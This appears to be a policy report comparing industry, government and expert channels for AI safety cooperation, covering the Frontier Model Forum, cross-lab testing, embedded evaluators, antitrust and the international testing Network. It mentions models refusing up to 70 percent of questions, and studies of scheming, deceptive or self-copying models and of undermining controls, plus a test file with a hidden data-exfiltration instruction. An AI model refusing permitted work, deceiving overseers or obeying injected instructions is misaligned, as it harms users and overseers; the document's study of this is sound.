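# Can government diplomacy replace industry channels for AI safety cooperation?

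## The channels and how to compare them

AI safety cooperation is the exchange of information, access and promises among organizations that want to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The companies that build these systems do some of this among themselves. Since 2023, governments have added testing institutes, international summits and official talks between the United States and China, and these now do some of the same work. Whether these government channels could replace the companies' own depends on the task, since a channel that suits a promise between presidents may be useless for sharing the details of a software flaw.

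Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Leading US developers share safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the FMF's *Membership* criteria, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese company.

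*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes alignment research, roughly, as the search for ways to make AI systems do what people want and avoid what they don't. It also mentions control techniques, which keep AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside safe environments. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists some of the failures that worry researchers, including models that behave deceptively, become opaque in their reasoning or copy themselves when nobody intended it.

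A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount an advanced cyberattack. Others test the model's safeguards, often by searching for jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, reports that it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to top models. Its US counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President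 Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses the models of US adversaries, opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology, and works for US dominance of international standards. CAISSI is therefore both a scientific partner and a trade competitor to the foreign institutes that work with it.

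### Industry, official and expert channels

An industry channel is contact on safety matters between AI developers, either directly or through a body they fund. It involves security staff, safety researchers and sometimes chief executives. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise. Felstead argues that such direct contact allows deeper work and more hands-on exchange of expertise than an intermediary such as the FMF, which is better placed to arrange common principles and some sharing of information.

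An official channel is contact between governments or their agencies, from technical institutes to heads of state. The US and UK institutes have carried out a joint testing exercise, and a ten-member international network (the Network) brings such institutes together. At the level of heads of state, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Government institutes also commonly test foreign companies' models. This contact is between a state and a firm, but it makes most sense to count it as official because the testers answer to a government and may pass what they learn to its allies.

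An expert channel, which diplomats often call track two, is contact between scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened experts on AI in national security. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these meetings with helping to prepare the US–China government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

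The channels connect different parties. The FMF's members are all American, so there is no comparable industry body between the United States and China for diplomacy to replace. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found extensive academic contact between the two countries, some cooperation in industry and much less between the governments. Its industry examples are mainly commercial, such as Microsoft's research laboratory in China, and do not show rival developers exchanging safety findings. The practical question for the United States and China is therefore often whether governments can create a channel, while among American developers, or between them and the British government, it is whether governments can take over an existing one.

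### The tasks

Safety cooperation covers seven fairly distinct tasks. They differ in what the parties have to share and, perhaps more importantly, in who has it to begin with.

| Task | What has to pass | Who holds it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing findings about dangers | Jailbreaks, signs of attack, evidence of a dangerous capability | Mostly developers; governments hold intelligence and weapons knowledge |
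| Agreeing on tests | Methods, scoring rules, thresholds | Developers, institutes and outside researchers |
| Opening models to outside testers | Access, ideally before release | Developers |
| Reporting incidents | Prompt notice of an accident or dangerous event | Usually the developer, sometimes the victim |
| Building a common scientific view | Evidence and expert judgment | Scientists in many institutions |
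| Spreading safety methods | Papers, code and practical know-how | Developers and academic researchers |
| Making commitments | A promise to do something or refrain from it | Each party for itself; states can add legal force |

Felstead's list of ways developers could collaborate overlaps heavily with this one. It includes mutual testing, sharing incidents and near misses, exchanging alignment methods, setting common standards, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. He adds sharing computing power and jointly creating models for safety work, which are better seen as ways to do several of the tasks than as tasks themselves.

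The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing findings from reporting incidents, two similar activities that proposals for government reporting systems sometimes treat as one. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while a report follows a defined event and normally goes one way, from a company to an authority. Near misses often fall below the threshold for a report, and the Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits them better. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties, but the distinction still seems right to us as a matter of design, because an authority can receive reports without passing any information on to other developers.

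The tasks also require different amounts of joint work. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that endorse a common view or goal and then act separately, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue the goal together. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed. Making a commitment can require only coordination, but agreeing on a test usually requires collaboration, because two teams may read the same instructions differently and discover this only when both run the test.

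### Four tests of a channel

Technical depth is how much detail a channel can carry and its participants can use. We can judge it by what participants have actually exchanged. A working jailbreak, with the prompts and data needed to reproduce it, has much more depth than a communiqué that mentions cyber risk. The recipient also needs staff who can act on the material, so the number and experience of technical people at each end are useful indicators. It is stronger evidence if the recipient repaired a safeguard or changed a test as a result of the exchange. Some important knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together rather than from documents, so a channel that carries only documents will miss it.

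Speed is how long news of an event or finding takes to reach those who need it, measured in days or hours to notification. It excludes the time needed to build the channel. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, but in November The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still quoted an investor asking what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end. Nobody can yet measure how quickly a warning would travel through it. Faster reporting is not always better. The FMF warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports, so the first notice and the full account should be timed separately.

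Candor is how far participants reveal facts that embarrass or disadvantage them. Strong evidence would be a developer disclosing a failed safety test, or a government admitting that a model built under its own program had done damage. A promise to disclose counts for less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI at 25 percent on sharing information with peers and governments, in part because the company wrote only that it "may" do so. Published results count for more than promises, but developers publish them inconsistently. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, reports a count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release over the past year.

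Both of those measures concern public documents, so candor is the hardest of the four to judge. People may speak more frankly in a confidential channel than in print, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Felstead found very few public details of how sharing among FMF members works, which is consistent with either frank exchange or hardly any exchange. We can still compare the incentives to hold back. The FMF says that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive harm or legal liability. Companies have more reason to fear penalties when they talk to a regulator and competitive harm when they talk to a rival.

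Resilience is whether a channel keeps working when relations between its participants or their governments break down. The evidence is which meetings were held or canceled and which messages were answered during a dispute. Official US–China engagement on AI safety has a poor record on this test. It stopped for two years before the 2026 agreement to resume it, according to The Korea Times. Industry channels face different shocks, including competition law. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded. The companies disagree about how serious this is. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for safety coordination, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the companies did not need one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

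The indicators of cooperation in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include membership of the institutes' network, signatures on joint statements, joint evaluations, information-sharing arrangements, joint safety notices and multinational exercises. These are easy to count and help show where a channel exists. But a joint evaluation is a very different achievement from a signature, and a memorandum on information sharing may go unused. Records of what passed through a channel, and when, therefore deserve more weight.

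### Three meanings of "replace"

The claim that governments can replace an industry channel may mean that they could do its work, that they would do it, or that they would do it well enough that the industry channel could end. People often argue for one of these and then conclude another.

Whether governments could do a task depends on their staff, legal powers and access to the facts. UK AISI's technical staff are evidence that a state can recruit people with the skills for testing. Access to the facts is less certain. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before either could notify the other. The official channel would therefore depend on the companies for its information.

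Whether governments would share their testers' findings depends on their interests and will. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit, Trump said of the American lead over China, "I'm not looking to open it up." A government with capable testers may still prefer to keep their findings to itself. It may also share with allies what it would never share with a rival, so willingness has to be judged for each pair of countries.

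The hardest claim to establish is that governments would do it well enough to let the industry channel lapse, because this requires comparing the channels on all four tests. If an official channel is more candid but slower, closing the industry one still sacrifices speed. The two can also coexist or be combined. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks work to improve the sharing of information and incidents second in importance on its agenda, considers industry consortia, government-convened forums, and hybrids of the two. Industry can also substitute for government. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the leading developers at first wanted federal oversight, then reportedly began planning a standards body of their own. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google,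 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Why state control matters

All of this assumes that developers are free to talk to one another. State control would end that freedom. A frontier developer is under state control if its government owns or directs it in such a way that staff need official permission for outside contacts. Shareholding is a poor guide to whether they need permission, which is the deciding criterion. A government with a small non-voting stake might leave safety staff free to call their counterparts elsewhere, while a government that owned no shares could forbid the call on security grounds.

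Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies but argues that nationalization has already begun through means such as equity stakes, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes. The events of 2026 lend this some support. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models and later allowed it to restore access, and OpenAI limited an early release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. The article also describes early talks about a 5 percent public share in leading developers, which would need congressional approval. None of these measures amounts to state control as defined above, since they governed who could use a model and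 who might own part of a company, not whether its researchers could speak to a rival's. In March 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that nationalization did not seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

The possibility still needs a separate judgment for each task, because state control could close an industry channel before an official one has been shown to work. With private developers, the industry channel can stay open until then. If it closed early, the official channel would be the only one permitted, however slow or shallow.

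## How AI developers share safety information with one another

A government that wanted to replace the industry channel would first have to match what that channel already does, and only some of that is public. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they ran on each other's models in 2025, but almost everything that developers share through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) stays confidential. Since autumn 2026, both companies have also opened their offices to outside evaluators.

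### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, they tasked it with building secure ways to share information about AI risks. They took another twenty months to agree on what to share. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to define the scope of sharing and set up legal protections. In the meantime, the Forum took the easier step of briefing members on lessons from material that one of them was publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks disclosed by Anthropic and OpenAI's threat reports. It also helped notify researchers at the other companies.

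In March 2025 every member signed a voluntary agreement that went further. It covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from).
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might share who the attackers are, how they got in, or technical traces that would help others recognize them.
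- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, mounting cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Warnings about dangerous new abilities are probably the most commercially sensitive kind of safety information to share, because a company that gives one also tells its rivals how far its research has got.

A company with information that fits one of these categories shares it through a private channel maintained by the Frontier Model Forum, under rules meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum tries to connect the teams at each company that build defenses against the risk. Those teams may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including repairing safeguards, designing evaluations, planning for incidents, and generating artificial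 training data to close a known safety gap. Under these terms, a company that learned of a rival's new capability through the channel could not use that knowledge to plan a competing product. It is unclear from the Forum's public accounts whether every member receives everything, whether the Forum's staff check what comes in, or how long delivery takes.

The channel appears to have technical depth, according to the Frontier Model Forum's own reports. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the exchanges to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions in biology or cybersecurity that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May 2026, the Forum added that shared information had led to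 concrete safety and security improvements across member companies, which, if true, is strong evidence of technical depth.

Outsiders cannot confirm how well the Forum's information-sharing agreement works. The Forum has named no case in which a warning from one company led another to repair a safeguard, and its updates on the agreement do not give the number or speed of exchanges. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, found the details of implementation and use unclear. The 2026 updates reduce this uncertainty a little by identifying the kinds of material shared, but they do not show whether all six members contribute or whether any company withholds its worst findings.

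Some of the secrecy is justified, since attackers can use a working jailbreak until every affected company has fixed it. But the Forum could publish the number of exchanges and the typical delay without revealing their contents. Until it does, the only evidence that the channel is fast or candid is what its participants say.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He was speaking for one of those channels, so his opinion is not neutral, but the Forum's history gives it some support. The Forum's members were all American and already had a common forum, yet they still needed a year to settle the terms. Governments that start with less trust would probably take longer.

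### Members and absentees

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and the Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its documents and announcements, shows no new members between then and September 2026. Sharing under the agreement began among members only, so an outsider such as xAI has to learn of a new jailbreak some other way, even if it also works on xAI's models. The Forum recognized this gap in its February 2026 update and planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to explore sharing with governments, which would make part of the industry channel a hybrid of industry and government.

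The Forum's published material does not explain why it has no Chinese members, but DeepSeek or any other Chinese company would find it hard to join for two reasons, whatever its safety record. First, export-control law restricts the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Meserole asked the government to clarify what security information companies may share under that law even within the industry. Second, members now use the Forum to defend themselves against Chinese companies that copy their models.

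### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because these would otherwise have interrupted the tests.

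Anthropic mainly studied how the models behaved in difficult or high-stakes simulations, often over many turns of conversation. The company, as quoted by VentureBeat, wanted to compare findings because such scenarios can vary in more ways than any single team could explore. OpenAI tested for conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination (confident but false answers) and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

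When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, both published results that were partly unfavorable to their own. According to VentureBeat, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, generally resisted jailbreaks well, and OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

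The two companies' tests of each other's models are strong evidence of candor. They are also good evidence of technical depth, because each company let a competitor's specialists use tests it had not designed. The evidence is limited, though, because the models were already public, so the findings came too late to delay a release, and both companies knew from the start that they were producing something for publication. A company might behave quite differently if a rival found a serious flaw in an unreleased flagship model.

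AI developers do not seem to test one another's models routinely. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that competing laboratories do so before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month. He would have had little reason to propose this if it were already common practice. His proposal would also demand considerably more of developers than the 2025 exercise did, since a competitor would see a product early and perhaps have a say in whether it was ready.

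### Model copying and commercial interest

The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation." Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher." Developers do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone does it on a large scale to another company's model, in breach of the terms of service. The companies exchange information to recognize such attempts, much as cybersecurity firms share data about attackers.

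Copying is both a safety problem and a commercial one. Meserole points out that distillation transfers the teacher model's capabilities without its safeguards, so if the copier releases the student model openly, anyone can use those capabilities without restriction. A person familiar with estimates by US officials told Bloomberg that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part in the information sharing. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

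The publicity around the exchange on copying is weak evidence that companies share most readily when they have a common competitor, although the case fits that explanation. OpenAI was pressing Congress to act on copying at about the same time, so it had a reason to talk about this exchange and no similar reason to talk about a routine warning over a jailbreak. The agreement on jailbreaks and threats also came about a year earlier.

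AI developers are likely to share safety information often when disclosing it does them little harm, and rarely when it could set them back. Reporting a suspicious account that seems to be copying a model does the company almost no harm and hurts a competitor of every member. Passing on a jailbreak is a little embarrassing and helps rivals fix their own models. Admitting that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability reveals progress, and admitting that it deceived its testers could delay a launch or attract a regulator. The Forum's record is consistent with this pattern. It claims that members have shared the information the agreement covers, which would include capabilities of concern, but its examples are vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols.

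In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published unflattering results, even though they had no common adversary in doing so. These tests are the main evidence that shared commercial interest, which seems to make cooperation easier, isn't strictly necessary. Conflicting commercial interests would also limit cooperation between governments. Copying sets the interests of American companies against those of Chinese ones, so an official channel between the two countries could hardly carry warnings about it as the Forum does.

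### Antitrust law and the proposal to slow down together

Competition law affects some kinds of safety cooperation much more than others. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several antitrust experts have pointed to a past statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information, and exchanging details of a jailbreak looks similar. Joint action to stop rivals from copying models through distillation is legally riskier, because antitrust law is often meant to prevent leading companies from jointly shutting out a cheaper rival. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. An agreement to delay new models is even harder to justify legally, since competitors normally break the law when they jointly restrict what they bring to market.

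In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models, citing that summer's incidents with AI agents and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. He proposed permanent outside evaluators, coordination among leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for the coordination among developers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed his call, Fladgate reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

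The reaction from Washington was cool. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust authorities, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He worried that both would protect the leading companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, made much the same complaint. Other critics thought that existing legal doctrines already allowed companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks.

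OpenAI's view that no waiver was necessary seems to contradict Anthropic's, but the companies may have been discussing different things. OpenAI's Chris Lehane was talking about safety conversations, which he said OpenAI had been having with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted a slower pace. A lawyer could easily see legal risk in an agreed slowdown but not in the conversations.

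By October the request had apparently grown. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The legal question was still unsettled in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

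Any company can still slow down by itself, as OpenAI did at the end of September when it cancelled a release over safety concerns, but it cannot easily stop its rivals from using the time to overtake it. A government could remedy this weakness of the industry channel by granting the waiver or by imposing the same delay on everyone.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body to agree on common rules without such help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are modeling it on the self-regulatory organization that oversees American brokers and investment firms. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, decide how companies should carry out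 their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors.

The White House had reportedly told the three companies to reach a consensus among themselves before the government went further, so the plan arose partly because the government had not acted. The working group had not decided whether the body should run its own tests, or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing center, which some members thought lacked the resources to keep up. The organizers did not expect the body to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first. Critics feared that it would become a barrier to entry, a concern similar to Ferguson's objection to the waiver.

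### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's proposal for permanent outside evaluators needed no waiver, and the companies have moved faster on it. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026, and Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access." Such evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, whereas earlier outside testers usually received a model and a limited time to examine it.

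In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic may require it to remove material in a few categories defined in advance, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

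Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators access to information instead of publishing more of it. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as how much computing power the company uses, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see such information and report reasoned conclusions about it. The arrangement also indicates how much trade secrets limit direct sharing between rivals. If Anthropic will not discuss its architecture with evaluators working in its own offices, it is very unlikely to discuss it with OpenAI.

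OpenAI made similar arrangements with four organizations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at the company studying whether its models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week on-site review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

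OpenAI's terms for Apollo are tighter than Anthropic's. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any omission or refusal limits its conclusions.

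In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. She said that conversations with staff show outside researchers what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the program falls short of what Altman had promised.

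He seems right, because an employee who needed clearance to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. Apollo's right to describe what it could not see is still valuable, because readers can discount its conclusions accordingly. The FMF's members offer outsiders nothing comparable. The evaluators have yet to produce their main reports, and the first real test of candor will come when one of them finds something damaging.

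OpenAI presents its program partly as a way to meet the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Anthropic compares its program to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state and banks cannot refuse them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A government could supply the authority METR lacks if it had enough people able to do the work. Unlike the companies' own safety staff, METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its researchers can apply what they learn about a badly designed test at one company to their work at the other, provided they keep each company's confidential information to themselves.

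## Agreeing on how to test a model

Two competent teams can test the same AI model and report different scores without either making a mistake. This makes it hard for one government or company to rely on another's results. Since November 2024, the Network of government institutes has been trying to agree on methods. Its members have published three joint testing exercises and one guide.

### Why two teams get different scores

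A score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. The testing team writes a prompt telling the model what to do and decides which tools it can use, such as a program for running code. The team also sets a computing budget, often as a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It chooses a temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and decides how many attempts the model gets at each task and what counts as success.

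The last two decisions alone can change a score a lot. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 tasks ten times. It always solves 30 of them, solves another 40 about half the time, and never solves the other 30. A team that averages over all attempts reports a success rate of 50 percent (30 plus half of 40). A team that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds reports about 70 percent, because the model will almost certainly solve each of the 40 at least once in ten tries. The lower figure is a better guide to how reliable the model would be as an assistant, while the higher one is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

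Models often solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which two models each attempted 79 hacking puzzles ten times. One model had mixed results on 45 of them, and the other on 39.

Scoring is harder when a task has no single right answer. Many teams use another model, called a judge, to grade the responses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether they can run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The tested model gave practical advice and recommended consulting a lawyer or a testing service. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its level of detail seemed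 to encourage the test. Two teams could therefore report different safety rates for the same answers if one used a judge model and the other used human reviewers.

Language also affects results. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put the same 75 harmful prompts to a small Llama model in six languages. It counted no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined. Software did both the translating and the grading, so errors in those steps may account for some of the difference. Even a perfect translation can change what a prompt tests. Canadian reviewers in Vij and colleagues' exercise pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation in Canada, where his copyright expired in 2016.

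### The Network and its three exercises

The Network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so it and the United States need another channel for any exchange on testing.

In late 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and focused its work on the science of evaluation. The US testing center hosted a meeting in San Diego that December, and the United Kingdom is the Network's coordinator for 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The new name leaves out "safety," which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs.

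The three exercises progressed from standard test questions to agents that use tools. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) compared each member's role in all three and found no later exercise.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (language tests) | Two as everyday agents and two on hacking tasks, all unnamed |
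| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts in the English set, plus a cybersecurity strand | 156 agent tasks per language and 119 hacking puzzles |
| US role | Joint leader | Minor input | None recorded |

In the 2024 pilot, the American team found that Llama performed much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. From the first two exercises, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* draws the broader lesson that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes."

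In the main part of the second exercise, Singapore tested how two models responded to prompts about privacy, intellectual property, crime and jailbreaks. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the test. Human reviewers found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, by no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the models' defenses were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, though, one model scored about 14 percent lower in English than in its best other language. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 19 percent in Japanese. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to local culture, trying several judges, and running each test more than once, which this exercise mostly did not do.

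The third exercise had two strands. In Singapore's strand, agents received tasks such as finding a fake passport, or reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. On average, one of the two models passed 46 percent of the tasks and the other passed 23 percent. Neither model passed more than 57 percent in any language, whereas the best results in the second exercise had reached about 99 percent.

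Seah and colleagues treat this as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. We think it is weak evidence, because the pass rate measures competence as well as safety. On some tasks a model failed if it could not operate its tools, and in English about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The sample was also small, with 156 tasks and a single run, so chance alone could move a pass rate by about eight percentage points in either direction. The two judge models disagreed with humans on roughly a quarter of the tasks, usually because they were too lenient, and this finding is more useful to other testers.

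The UK-led strand came closest to testing why teams get different results. Testers from the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union gave two open models the same hacking puzzles with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference, and most of the setting changes had little effect. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference in the main statistical analysis, and raising the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.

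Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate but hardly changed the other's, probably because the other model had two additional settings that limited randomness. A team that copied only the temperature from someone else's report could therefore get a different result. The temperature-sensitive model is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in UK AISI's summary, apparently because someone mixed up the labels.

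The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Messages suggesting a fault in the test environment appeared in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. A more capable model would probably have worked around many of these faults, but a team that overlooked them could underestimate what a model can do.

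### The missing American team

Neither the evaluation report nor Australia's Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the United States as a participant in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues also record it as absent. Its involvement had already declined by the second exercise, where they found only minor American input to the cybersecurity analysis, though they rate the evidence for this as low. The department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also omits the United States from the participants in that exercise.

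None of these accounts gives a reason, but one possibility is that the US center's priorities changed. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the center in June 2025 to develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards. But the exercise was published only a month later, so much of the work must already have been under way.

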